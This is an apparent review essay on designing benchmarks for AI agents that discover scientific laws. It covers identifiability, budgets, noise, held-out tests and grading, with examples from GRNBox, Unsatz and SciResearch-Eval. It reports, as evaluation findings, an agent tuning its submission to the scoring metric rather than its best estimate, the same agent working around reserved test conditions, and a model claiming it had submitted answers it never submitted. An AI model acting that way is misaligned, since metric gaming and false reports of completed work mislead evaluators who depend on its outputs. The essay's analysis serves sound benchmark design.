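An agent that recites Newton's law will now be wrong, but it can still use most of what it remembers. In the gravity example, it can assume that the force depends on the two masses and the distance, and that the masses multiply, which leaves only the exponent and the constant unknown. Without noise, two measurements are enough to find the exponent, because doubling the distance divides the force by 2.83 (2 to the power 1.5) instead of 4. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes NewtonBench for keeping the family of formulas and PhysGym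 for giving the agent the relevant variables. Its simulated worlds include invisible particles and extra dimensions, so the agent must first work out what kinds of thing exist.

Designers can also measure recall instead of trying to eliminate it. *SciGame* (2026) notes that few benchmarks pair an original law with an altered one, or compare an agent's answers from prior knowledge alone with its answers after experiments. If an agent does well on the original law without any data and badly on the altered one, its success on the original is weak evidence of discovery. Including an unaltered case also tests for false positives, because an agent that has learned to expect a changed law may report one where there is none. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes one scene with normal physics alongside others that each change one law.

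The most thorough defence is to generate new rules for every test. In GRNBox, one of BroadBox's dry environments, the agent investigates an invented network of nodes that raise or lower one another, like genes. According to the Broad Institute's *Get started*, all participants face the same networks within a round, and the next round uses new ones. Remembering an old network is therefore no use, though knowing how the designer generates networks can still help. In notes published by the Broad Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checked its noise estimate for World 2 against the noise it had measured in World 1. It had also started World 1 with an assumption about the pattern of connections that had scored well in an earlier entry, but dropped the assumption after the data showed no such pattern.

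This is a fairly harmless kind of recall, since biologists also know what gene networks tend to look like. But it favours agents that have practised on the same generator. Designers who want to compare agents should give them equal practice or change the generator from time to time.

### Whether the permitted experiments can reveal the answer

Making the rules unfamiliar can leave the agent with a question that no experiment can answer. Compare the earlier system, in which X1 acts on Y through X2, with one in which X2 does nothing:

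System P: X2 = 2 × X1, Y = 3 × X2
System Q: X2 = 2 × X1, Y = 6 × X1

Suppose the agent can set X1 and read all three variables, but cannot set X2. If it sets X1 to 1, both systems give X2 = 2 and Y = 6. If it sets X1 to 5, both give X2 = 10 and Y = 30. The two systems give the same results for every value of X1, so the agent can only guess whether X2 affects Y, and the evaluator learns nothing about its ability from the answer.

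The question lacks identifiability, meaning the permitted experiments cannot single out the correct answer even in principle. The designer can fix this by letting the agent set X2. With X1 held at 0 and X2 set to 1, Y is 3 in system P and 0 in system Q. The designer could instead ask for the total effect of X1 on Y, which is 6 in both systems, or give credit to an agent that says it cannot tell.

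Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built a program that detects this problem automatically. It asks how much each measurement would change if each unknown number in the rules changed slightly. To apply it here, write the rules with three unknowns:

X2 = a × X1
Y = b × X2 + c × X1

System P has a = 2, b = 3, c = 0, and system Q has a = 2, b = 0, c = 6. If the agent sets X1 to x, it measures X2 = ax and Y = (ab + c)x. Starting from system P, the measurements respond to small changes in the unknowns at these rates:

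| Measurement | Per unit of a | Per unit of b | Per unit of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | x | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 3x | 2x | x |

The column for b is twice the column for c. If b rises by 1 and c falls by 2, neither measurement changes. Lowering b by 3 and raising c by 6 turns system P into system Q, so the two systems give the same measurements.

In general, the program fills a matrix S with these rates, where

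S_ij = ∂(measurement i) / ∂(unknown j)

and computes its rank, the number of independent columns. Here the rank is 2 and there are three unknowns, so some combination of changes is invisible. The program identifies that combination from the null space of the matrix, the set of changes that leave every measurement as it was. A matrix can also have full rank but be so close to losing it that realistic data would not separate the unknowns. Shetty and Braga-Neto call such a system practically non-identifiable.

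The program then checks whether another permitted experiment would help. It leaves the experimental settings as symbols and tests whether the invisible change stays invisible at every setting. In the example, the change in Y is 2x × 1 − x × 2, which is 0 for every x. The agent gets one of three verdicts: it already has enough data and needs to think harder, it should run a different experiment of the permitted kind, or no permitted experiment can help.

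One test case comes from pharmacology. When a patient swallows a drug, its concentration in the blood depends on the ratio of the fraction absorbed to the volume through which the drug spreads. Sampling the blood four times as often, or for 72 hours instead of 24, does not separate the two quantities. An intravenous dose does, because all of it reaches the blood. Pharmacologists already use this method, and the program recommended it.

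The test can prove that no experiment can help only if there is an explicit formula. With a black-box simulator, it can only try a sample of experiments. It also covers only small changes around one set of values, so it can miss a second solution far away. The pharmacology example has one, since swapping the absorption and elimination rates and adjusting the absorbed fraction gives an identical curve.

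Among 62 systems of differential equations in an existing benchmark, Shetty and Braga-Neto found 60 identifiable from the initial data, so the fault is not everywhere. They did find it in DiscoverPhysics. There the agent releases test particles into a simulated world, records their paths, and finally submits a program that predicts motion together with a written explanation. A language model grades the explanation against a rubric. In two of the 11 public worlds, called "fractional" and "circle", the top grade requires the agent to attribute the force to a fractional operator, a type of generalized derivative, and not to an ordinary power law. But for these worlds the two descriptions are mathematically the same. A fractional operator of order α gives a force proportional to

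1 / r^(3 − 2α)

so α = 0.75 is simply a force that falls with distance to the power 1.5. An agent that reports this power law has described the world correctly and still misses the top grade.

Shetty and Braga-Neto then looked at published results for 13 models, averaged over five runs per world. In the two faulty worlds, models predicted motion accurately in 15 cases, and their explanations fell short of the pass mark in all 15. In the identifiable worlds, explanations fell short in 5 of the 9 cases with accurate predictions. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

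That comparison is weaker than it looks because 11 of the 15 cases come from the fractional world, where the rubric has another error. The rubric describes a force that decays more slowly than usual, but the simulated force decays faster, so an accurate explanation would contradict the rubric even without the equivalence problem. With only the four cases from the circle world, the same test gives a probability of about 18%. The mathematical equivalence is certain and is reason enough to correct the rubrics, but it is much less clear how many failures it caused.

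In three other worlds, the agent can settle everything in the rubric, but only by going beyond the benchmark's default experiment. In the world with an extra dimension, just 5 of the 65 experiments the researchers tried could determine the dimension's size. A wrong answer there does reflect on the agent, which could have run a suitable experiment but may not have. Low scores alone don't show that a question is faulty. The world with invisible particles is identifiable, yet no model averaged above 0.56 for its explanation of that world. Shetty and Braga-Neto recommend checking every claim in a rubric before releasing a benchmark, which seems to take little work compared with running thirteen models on a question that has no answer.

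### Choosing the range, the noise and the price

An identifiable question can still be hard to answer if informative experiments are rare. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) simulates enzyme reactions in which the agent controls seven conditions, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. Some of the seven do not affect the hidden rate law, and the agent is not told which. Different mechanisms can also behave identically over part of the permitted range. For example, an inhibitor's effect cannot be detected in experiments that do not contain it. The designer largely determines how much skill the agent needs to find informative experiments by choosing the permitted range.

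Noise forces the agent to divide its limited experiments between repeating old ones and trying new ones. In a noise-free system, repeating a measurement is pointless, and a few exact values can be enough to identify a formula. Wiemann and colleagues add 5% noise to the paths that the agent sees but score its predictions against noise-free paths, so the agent isn't penalized for failing to predict random errors. They also mention that success on NewtonBench falls by half with even minimal noise. Rankings from noise-free tasks may therefore be poor predictors of how agents perform in laboratory work.

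The number of credits an experiment uses affects which kinds of experiment the agent runs. To separate a direct effect from an indirect one, an agent may hold one node fixed while changing another, as in an invented example in the Broad Institute's *How we measure the process*. In GRNBox, an experiment that sets two nodes uses three credits, while a single-node experiment uses one. The agent can often get the same information from two single-node experiments. In system P, it can set X1 and X2 separately and work out that the rise in X2 accounts for the whole change in Y. This works only in linear systems. If the rules contain interactions, the agent has to run the two-node experiment.

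### A network too large for its budget

World 1 of GRNBox shows how these choices combine. The following account relies on the notes Claude Opus 5 wrote as it worked. The notes come without a score, and the Broad Institute's *What does it mean to do science?* still lists the preprint on the platform, *Scientific sandboxes for AI agents*, as forthcoming. The notes are also sometimes inconsistent. For example, they give the number of accepted experiments for World 3 as 18 in one place and 16 in another.

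World 1 has 64 nodes. The agent had to estimate the direct effect of every node on every other and predict the results of six reserved conditions. It had 28 credits and could make six calls to the simulator with up to four conditions in each, for a maximum of 24 conditions. It could not set 16 of the nodes, and it discovered some of these only when the simulator rejected a request. It set 17 different nodes, one of them both high and low, and ran no two-node conditions. Together with six rejections, that would account for all 24 conditions.

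The simulator reported each node's level as a logarithm. The agent converted the readings to ordinary levels, after which the network looked linear. If x_i is the distance of node i from its baseline, each node j that the agent was not holding fixed obeyed

x_j = sum over all other nodes i of (w_ij × x_i)

where w_ij is the direct effect of i on j. Every node thus has 63 unknown incoming effects, and each experiment supplies one equation about them. Suppose that only two of the effects, b and c, mattered, and that in one experiment the two source nodes moved by 0.2 and 0.1 while node j moved by 0.1. Then 0.2b + 0.1c = 0.1. This is true if b = 0.5 and c = 0, if b = 0 and c = 1, and for infinitely many other pairs.

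Seventeen interventions give at most 17 independent equations for 63 unknowns. Setting one node both high and low adds nothing here, because in a linear network the second result mirrors the first. The possible answers therefore span at least 46 dimensions, and all of them fit the data equally well. Even 24 successful interventions would leave 39 dimensions.

A larger budget would help only up to a point. The agent can set at most 48 nodes, which gives at most 48 equations, and two-node conditions add no new equations in a linear network. The outgoing effects of the 16 nodes it cannot set would remain undetermined, as with X2 in the choice between systems P and Q.

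The equations alone therefore cannot identify the network, and the agent has to add an assumption. A natural one is that most effects are zero, since an answer with few connections is then more plausible than one with many. If the network really is sparse enough and the experiments varied enough, that assumption can in principle make up for missing equations. The agent's results suggest that it did not do so here. It faced similar shortages in all three worlds:

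| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 64 | 26 | 61 |
| Nodes the agent cannot set | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| Credits | 28 | 12 | 18 |
| Different nodes the agent set | 17 | 12 | 18 |
| Unknown incoming effects per node | 63 | 25 | 60 |

For each of the 18 nodes it had set in World 3, the agent tried to predict the node's outgoing effects from its experiments on the other 17. The average correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.06, barely better than guessing. The result was similar for every statistical method it tried, including those that assume sparsity.

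For World 1, the agent expected its estimates to correlate with the truth at about 0.55 for the outgoing effects of nodes it had set, and at about 0.1 for all the others. These figures come from its own simulations, not from the grader. If they are right and the evaluator simply averages over all 64 nodes, the agent would score about 0.22. Most of the shortfall would come from the limited budget rather than from poor reasoning. A limited budget is not a flaw in itself, because real laboratories also have to choose what to measure, but it makes a raw score hard to interpret unless the evaluator also works out how well a near-ideal investigator could do with the same budget.

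To choose a statistical method, the agent generated artificial networks that resembled World 1, applied about twenty methods to them, and scored the results with what it took to be GRNBox's metric, a separate correlation for each node's outgoing effects. The lasso, which sets weak effects to exactly zero, produced a better overall correlation with the true network than ridge regression did. But for nodes that the agent had never set, the lasso often made every outgoing effect zero. A correlation with a row of zeros is undefined, and the agent assumed that it would count as 0. Ridge regression makes effects small without removing them, so it could still earn a little credit for those nodes. The agent submitted the ridge estimates.

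This behaviour is sensible when the goal is a high score, but it means the submitted network was not necessarily the agent's best estimate of the real one. In World 3 the agent also applied a cubic transformation that made strong effects stand out, which raised its simulated score on measured nodes from 0.54 to 0.76. Designers can run the same kind of simulation before release and look for a metric under which the most accurate network also scores best. Hiding the metric would not be a good remedy, since agents should know how they are scored.

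### Reserving conditions for the final test

GRNBox refuses to run the six reserved conditions during the investigation, but the agent found ways to get most of the answers. When a reserved condition set a node high, the agent could set the same node low and reverse the signs of the result. It had tested this symmetry on one node, where the high result and the reversed low result correlated at 0.83, reasonably close given the noise.

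For reserved conditions that set two nodes, it combined two single-node results. Suppose that setting P to 1 moves Q to 0.5 and J to 0.4, and that setting Q to 1 moves J to 0.6 and does not change P. Setting both to 1 then moves J to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Only half of the second result is added because the first experiment had already moved Q halfway, so adding all of it would give 1.0, which is too high.

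With these two methods, the agent predicted four of the six reserved conditions without using its estimate of the network. It needed that estimate for one of the remaining two and for part of the other. Correct predictions would therefore be good evidence that the agent had recognized that the system was linear and symmetric, but weak evidence that it knew which nodes affect which.

Reserving a single condition is too little if the agent can run its mirror image. A designer could reserve a node altogether, so that the agent never sets it in either direction, alone or with other nodes. In a linear network, this brings back the identifiability problem, because the agent has no reliable way to learn what the node does. If the rules include interactions, the designer can instead let the agent set each node on its own and some nodes in pairs, and reserve other pairs for the evaluator. The results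 of the reserved pairs can't be calculated from the single-node experiments alone. The interactions need to follow some pattern that the agent can discover from the pairs it is allowed to run, or it will have no way to predict the reserved ones.

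## Asking for predictions and stated uncertainty

The agent in GRNBox could predict most of the reserved conditions by reversing or adding up results it already had. New combinations are harder to predict that way when the variables interact, as they often do in WhatWorkedBench. Changing the system, for example by holding a variable fixed, can reveal that an agent is wrong about what causes what.

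Questions about values outside the tested range catch a different mistake. Suppose an agent studies how much an animal eats (y) at different levels of food supply (x), and can set x anywhere from 0 to 2. Two formulas fit its data:

A: y = 10x / (10 + x)
B: y = 0.985x − 0.076x²

Between 0 and 2, the formulas never differ by more than 0.003. If each measurement is off by about 0.01, the agent would need a great many repeats to tell them apart. Further out, they have little in common:

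| Food supply x | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 1.666 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 6.67 | −10.70 |

Under formula A, the animal gradually gets full. Under formula B, it starts to eat less once the food supply passes about 6.5, and at a supply of 20 the formula gives a negative amount eaten.

A correct prediction at x = 20 is therefore good evidence that the agent has the right kind of rule. But if the agent could never measure beyond x = 2, the question partly tests its luck or its common sense about animals. It is fairer to let the agent take a few measurements well outside the usual range and then ask about values even further out.

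### Eighty worlds with hidden tests

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses all of these questions. It has 80 simulated systems, or "worlds", in 20 domains such as ecology, chemical reactions and networks. A generator writes each world as a short program from a private random seed. The agent is told what it can measure and control, but not the equations or how many unmeasured variables there are. Some signals are useless because they contain only noise or a delayed copy of another signal, and the agent isn't told which ones.

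The agent has a budget for experiments. In most worlds it can start a run from chosen values, give a variable a sudden push, hold a variable fixed for a while, or use some of the budget for a longer run from a wider range of starting values. It then writes candidate models in the programming language that defines the worlds. A standard fitting program estimates the coefficients, so agents compete on their equations and experiments, not curve-fitting.

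Only the agent's last submitted model counts. Ji and colleagues test it on up to three groups of experiments that the agent never saw:

- runs from starting conditions or inputs outside the ordinary range
- runs under interventions, including some that the agent could not buy
- runs several times longer than a standard run, and ten times longer in many worlds

Each group's error is the average, across signals, of the typical prediction error divided by that signal's spread. The model's error E is its highest group error, so excellent predictions elsewhere can't make up for a failure under intervention. In the 64 worlds without built-in randomness, the agent solves the world if E is below 0.1. In the other 16, the model must predict the distribution of results closely enough.

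Nine agents investigated each world once:

| Agent | Worlds solved, out of 80 | Runs that hit a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 20 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 12 |

The lead of the top two is statistically solid, but the other seven are too close to rank. Qwen hit its context or output limit in half its runs, so its score may understate its ability. Older methods that search for equations or train neural networks without an agent solved 14 of the 64 non-random worlds between them, compared with 39 for Astra alone.

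One of DeepSeek's failures is the food-supply example in real life. In an ecology world, its first model had a test error of 0.29. Its final model fitted the same eight runs far better, with 76% less error on the data it had bought, but its test error was 126. At the lowest feed rate, the final model has the second population b changing at the rate

db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

In this model, a population below 0.97 shrinks, and one above 0.97 grows without limit. The population never got that high in any of DeepSeek's low-feed runs. One hidden test, at a feed rate where the threshold was 1.8, started the population at about 7.3, and the model predicted that it would grow without limit. The first model had included a term, −0.054b³, that limited the population's growth.

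In 235 of the 510 runs with more than one submission, the final model predicted worse than an earlier one. Only 7 runs failed because the agent replaced a model that would have passed.

### Missing data or missing ideas

Agents failed in 490 of the 720 runs. To find out why, Ji and colleagues took the true equations, left the coefficients blank, and fitted them to the data the agent had collected in each failed run. In 268 cases (55%), the fitted equations passed all the hidden tests. In another 180 (37%), they passed only if the fit started from the true coefficients, and in the remaining 42 (9%) they failed even then. So in more than half of the failed runs, the agent had enough data to fit the coefficients if it had found the right form of the equations.

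These agents may not have had all the data they needed, because finding an equation takes much more data than finding a coefficient in a known one. Suppose the agent with the hungry animal already knew that the rule had the form y = bx/(b + x). Two or three measurements near x = 2 would determine b to within a few percent, which is enough to predict y at x = 20 quite accurately. But the same measurements wouldn't rule out formula B. Ji and colleagues set the budgets with a similar check, which also starts from the true equations, so a world that passes it could still be very hard to work out.

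A second comparison, which doesn't rely on the true equations, fits each agent's equations to another agent's data. In the worlds Astra solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's data. The failing agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 cases when fitted to Astra's data. Better data would therefore have made few of the failing agents' submitted models pass, though it might have helped the agents think of better models if they had seen it earlier.

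Hidden variables are also less of an obstacle than one might expect. Ji and colleagues gave four agents a second attempt at 18 worlds with every hidden variable visible. The agents succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8. In one network world, where all the variables were visible from the start, Astra and DeepSeek both correctly identified all 16 connections between the nodes, so a test that asked only which node affects which would have scored them equally. But Astra passed with an error of 0.094, while DeepSeek, which had assumed that the connections were linear, had an error of 0.97.

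Passing the hidden tests is strong evidence that a model predicts well, but weaker evidence that its mechanism is correct. Of the 230 models that passed, 224 contain different terms from the true program, and 25 have the wrong number of hidden variables. Many of these differences may be harmless, because two formulas can describe the same behaviour. But in the ecology world, Astra passed with an error of 0.091 even though its model differs from the true program in which population depletes which resource.

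Another way to test an agent's model of a system is to see whether it helps in a different system. Ji and colleagues built four sets of worlds in which a first world and a related one share a mechanism. Agents that started the related world with a correct program for the first, whether their own or supplied by the researchers, solved the related world in 15 of 42 runs. Agents without a correct program solved it in 5 of 64. In a control world without the shared mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, so the benefit seems to come from the shared mechanism and not just from having an example to copy. The numbers are small, and most runs failed even when the agent had a correct program.

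### Scoring a stated range

In most of its worlds, Unsatz asks for a model's predictions but not how sure the agent is of them. This omission matters when the agent's tools are unreliable. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) gives the agent a simulator that may be wrong and asks for a range around every answer.

The task is a standard laboratory problem. A heater warms the front of a plate of unknown material, and the back of the plate loses heat to the air. The agent must find the material's conductivity (how easily heat flows through it), how much heat it stores, and how fast the back loses heat. The agent starts with the results of one heating experiment and can design up to four more, choosing the heater power, duration and thermometer positions. It can also fit the simulator to its data, within a computing budget.

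For each property, the agent reports an estimate and a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. It must also predict a measurement at three times the permitted power and duration. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so the researchers know the exact answers.

The tasks come in six families:

| Family | What is wrong | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Weak data | The data cannot separate the three properties | Gives wide ranges or finds an experiment that separates them |
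| Missing physics | The simulator lacks something that affects the plate | Notices, and gives ranges that allow for it |
| Coarse simulator | The simulator's steps in time or space are too large | Refines the steps before blaming the physics |
| Missing physics, explicit wording | The same, but the task asks for the plate's actual physical properties | As for missing physics |
| Coarse simulator and missing physics | Both faults together | Fixes the steps, then still deals with the physics |
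| Choice of simulators | Several are on offer, of which one or none is right | Picks the right one, or notices that none fits |

The missing physics is a conductivity that changes with temperature, a glued joint inside the plate, heat radiating from the front, or heat escaping through the sides. In about 30% of the tasks nothing is missing, so an agent that always distrusts the simulator does badly. The final test has 93 tasks, and each of nine models attempted every task three times.

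Weston and colleagues grade each range with an established formula called the interval score, for which lower is better. If the agent reports a range from l to u,

score = (u − l) + 40 × (the distance by which the range misses the true value)

The distances are on a log10 scale, so being 10% too high costs the same for a large property as for a small one. Suppose the true conductivity is 0.70 and the agent reports a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The width is log10(1.75) − log10(0.80) = 0.34. The range misses the truth by log10(0.80) − log10(0.70) = 0.058, which costs 40 × 0.058 = 2.32. The total is 2.66. Other ranges for the same plate score as follows:

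| Range | Cost of width | Cost of miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 to 1.75 | 0.34 | 2.32 | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | 0.04 | 8.62 | 8.66 |

An agent does best under this formula by reporting its true 95% range. Suppose it raises the top of its range by a small amount d. The extra width always adds d to the penalty, but if the true value lies above the range, the miss also shrinks by d, which takes 40d off the penalty. Raising the top therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance that the true value lies above it. The agent should stop when that chance reaches 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the best range leaves out 2.5% at each end and contains the other 95%.

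The multiplier of 40 makes this a score for 95% ranges. With a multiplier of 20, the agent would widen its range only until the chance of a miss on each side fell to 1 in 20, which gives a 90% range. The agents in this study didn't see the formula and were told only that narrow ranges that miss would get a large penalty and needlessly wide ones a small penalty.

Weston and colleagues also report coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the agent's ranges. Coverage is easier to understand than the interval score but easier to fake. An agent could get 95% coverage by giving an extremely wide range for 19 of every 20 predictions and a badly wrong range for the other.

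### Confident answers from a wrong simulator

When the physics was right, the current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra had coverage of 95% or more in every family. When physics was missing, most models fell far short:

| Model (default settings) | Coverage | Interval score | Runs that named the missing physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 66% |
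| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 1.39 | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 1.43 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 1.76 | 0% |

The top two didn't rank highest by giving vague answers. Astra's estimates were typically off by about 0.2% and Opus's by about 17%, although Astra's ranges were no wider. The range of 0.80 to 1.75 in the worked example is Opus's answer to a practice task that asked for the plate's conductivity at room temperature. The conductivity rose with temperature, but Opus heated the plate hard every time, so it measured the conductivity of a hot plate and settled on a compromise of 1.2. A straight line through its two fits would have given 0.71 for a barely warmed plate. Astra added some gentle heating and reported 0.68 to 0.72.

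Unclear instructions don't explain much of the failure. An average over the temperatures in the experiment is arguably also a reasonable answer, but the coverage of the three Claude 5.5 models was between 48% and 66% even on the tasks with explicit wording.

Astra's 95% ranges contained the true value 94% of the time, but this average combines ranges that were too wide with ranges that missed too often. The ranges typically extended about 3% either side of the estimate, many times Astra's typical error, so most could have been narrower. All of them contained the true value when conductivity changed with temperature, but only 85% did when heat escaped through the sides. Designers should therefore report coverage separately for each kind of problem.

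Naming the missing physics helped, but it wasn't enough to make an agent's predicted ranges reliable. Opus's ranges contained the true value 77% of the time when it named the physics correctly. Astra's ranges contained it 82% of the time when it did not name the physics, probably because it often chose experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered. Two other language-model runs judged whether an agent had named the right effect, and their verdicts don't affect any score.

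Weston and colleagues then gave the three Claude 5.5 models hints. One hint, which explained that the simulator's error ranges assume the simulator is right and told the agent to widen them if it might not be, had almost no effect. Another described Astra's approach, which was to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, check that it fits, and rely on those data. This hint made interval scores 1.6 to 2.5 times better, and results were similar on a second set of new tasks.

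However, coverage barely changed. The agents' estimates got closer to the true values, but they also narrowed their ranges, so the true values often still fell just outside them. The hint worked best where it amounted to "heat gently". Opus's coverage rose from 73% to 98% for plates whose conductivity changes with temperature, but went from 35% to 32% for heat loss through the sides, where the agent has to think about timing.

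Letting the models think for longer helped far more. These are Opus's results when physics was missing:

| Reasoning setting | Typical output per run, in tokens | Coverage | Interval score compared with default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3,500 | 62% | |
| High | 5,100 | 76% | 2.9 times better |
| Extra high | 47,200 | 97% | 28 times better |
| Maximum | 75,700 | 93% | 23 times better |

The dip at the maximum setting occurs mostly because runs in which Opus used up its total token allowance without submitting an answer count as misses. This happened in 33 of 198 runs across all the tasks in this experiment. In 16 of those 33, Opus wrote that it had submitted an answer. When the researchers reran the 33 with twice the allowance, 22 produced an answer, and coverage on the missing-physics tasks rose to 99%.

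More thinking doesn't always improve a model's stated uncertainty. Qwen wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default and still had coverage of only 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse showed no clear improvement in interval score at their highest thinking settings, although Sonnet 4.5 and Muse didn't think for much longer at those settings. Fable, which writes six times as much as Astra by default, dropped to 80% coverage at its lowest setting. A score in this benchmark therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, and comparing models at their default settings partly compares how much thinking each company chose as the default.

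All of this evidence comes from heated plates. Weston and colleagues argue that recognizing a wrong model and working around it with measurements is a general skill, but they haven't yet tested this claim on other systems, and they have no results from human experts.

### A correct prediction from wrong properties

The agents also had to predict one measurement at three times the permitted power and duration. When physics was missing, the true result always fell inside the ranges that Astra and all the current Claude models gave. Yet many of the properties the same agents reported were badly wrong.

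This can happen with a glued joint. When heat flows steadily through a plate, the temperature difference between front and back is the heat flow multiplied by the plate's total resistance. If the material has a resistance of 1.00 and the joint adds 0.14, the simulator, which has no joint, can match the data only by giving the material a resistance of 1.14. Conductivity is the inverse of resistance here, so the agent reports a conductivity that is 12% too low (1/1.14 = 0.88). This error makes up exactly for the missing joint at any heat flow. If the heat flow triples, for example, the true and simulated temperature differences are both 3 × 1.14 = 3.42.

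Weston and colleagues show a practice task with a joint in which the best fit is also 12% too low. Because the plate's temperature changes over time in this task, the two errors do not cancel perfectly. The fit looks excellent, but it leaves a regular pattern of small errors, up to about 25 times the noise, which the agent should have taken as a warning.

None of the agents' predictions missed, partly because their ranges were wide. With true 95% ranges, about one in 20 should have missed. Still, an agent can pass a predictive test with a wrong model, even if the test is well outside the range it could explore.

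An evaluator can expose the errors by asking questions for which they don't cancel. A piece of the same material with the same thickness but no joint has a resistance of 1.00, and the agent will predict 1.14. A plate twice as thick with one joint has a resistance of 2.14, and the agent will predict 2.28. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which mistakes an agent will make can ask several different kinds of question.

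### Several tasks for one environment

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a general testing procedure called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. When the agent is ready, it moves to a test environment, where it has an explicit goal and part of the original environment has been altered or hidden. The score depends only on what the agent does in the test environment, so the agent doesn't have to write down its knowledge in a particular form. This makes it possible to compare language models with people.

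AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid. Some resemble simple video games, and others imitate things like plant growth. Each world has three tasks:

- **Fill in the gap.** The agent watches a sequence of moves with parts of the grid hidden, then picks the correct final picture from six options.
- **Spot the change.** The agent plays in a version of the world where one rule changes at some point, and must report when it changed.
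- **Reach a goal.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without resetting.

An agent that partly misunderstands the rules may pass one of these tasks but is less likely to pass all three. In Warrier and colleagues' runs of AutumnBench, however, the agent explores again for each task and knows beforehand which kind is coming, so it can look only for what that task requires. A stricter version would tell the agent about all three kinds of task, let it explore once, and then give it all three.

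In the original study, people scored far higher than the five models, the best of which was OpenAI's o3 with 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 39.9%, compared with 90.2% for people. The comparison favors people, because their score is based on the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt.

The model scores are also out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a separate set of grid games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on it in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. ARC-AGI-3 scores outcomes, giving more credit for finishing the games in fewer moves, so these results don't directly show how well the models would do on AutumnBench. They would very likely do much better than Opus 4.6.

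The three AutumnBench tasks differ in how well they test knowledge. When the task is to reach a goal pattern, a program that acts at random succeeds within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time on average, and every time in nine of the 43 worlds. Opus 4.6's 55.8% on this task is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. When the task is to spot a change, the scoring formula gives full marks for reporting the right moment, 0.71 for reporting it at twice the right time, and about 0.2 for reporting it extremely late. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.198, about what an agent would score by reporting every change extremely late.

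Low scores can also mislead, because a system can have the right rules and use them poorly. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact rules of every world, and people clearly beat it on all three kinds of task. The program looked for changes by acting at random, and it searched no more than 10 moves ahead when planning.

Language models can have the same problem. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software in which an agent writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen, and uses it to search for a good plan. At the start of one ARC-AGI-3 level, an agent without the search tool had a program that reproduced all 252 of its recorded moves. It still needed 233 moves to finish the level, while an agent with the tool needed 65. A designer who wants a planning task to test knowledge could give every agent the same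 search tool, much as Unsatz gives every agent the same fitting program.

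## Grading answers by program instead of by a language model

A program can mark a numerical prediction by subtracting the true value. Stated rules are harder to mark, because an agent can express the same rule in many ways. The designer can ask for the rules in a form that a fixed program can compare with the ground truth (programmatic grading), or let the agent write freely and have a language model judge the text (model-based grading). A program always gives the same answer the same mark, costs almost nothing to run and doesn't reward good writing, but it can only mark what the designer thought to ask for.

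### Edges of a causal graph

To show which variables directly cause which, the agent can submit a list of arrows, or edges. Suppose the hidden system has four edges: A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D. A cautious agent submits only A→B. A bold agent submits an edge for every pair of variables: A→B, A→C, A→D, B→C, D→B and D→C. Two of these are correct, two point backwards, and two join variables that have no direct link.

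*CAMO* (2026), a system for finding causes in simulated societies, uses the standard formulas:

precision = correct edges ÷ submitted edges
recall = correct edges ÷ true edges
F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Another common measure is the edit distance, which counts the pairs of variables that the agent got wrong.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
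| Cautious | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 | 3 (three missing) |
| Bold | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 (two reversed, two extra) |

The two agents have the same F1 for opposite reasons. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in systems of four to seven variables. A classical statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions had a precision of 66.9% and a recall of 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 35.0% and 29.6%, and GPT-5.4 had 36.3% and 19.3%. Newer models have overtaken both. GPT-5.4's average F1 was 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for random graphs.

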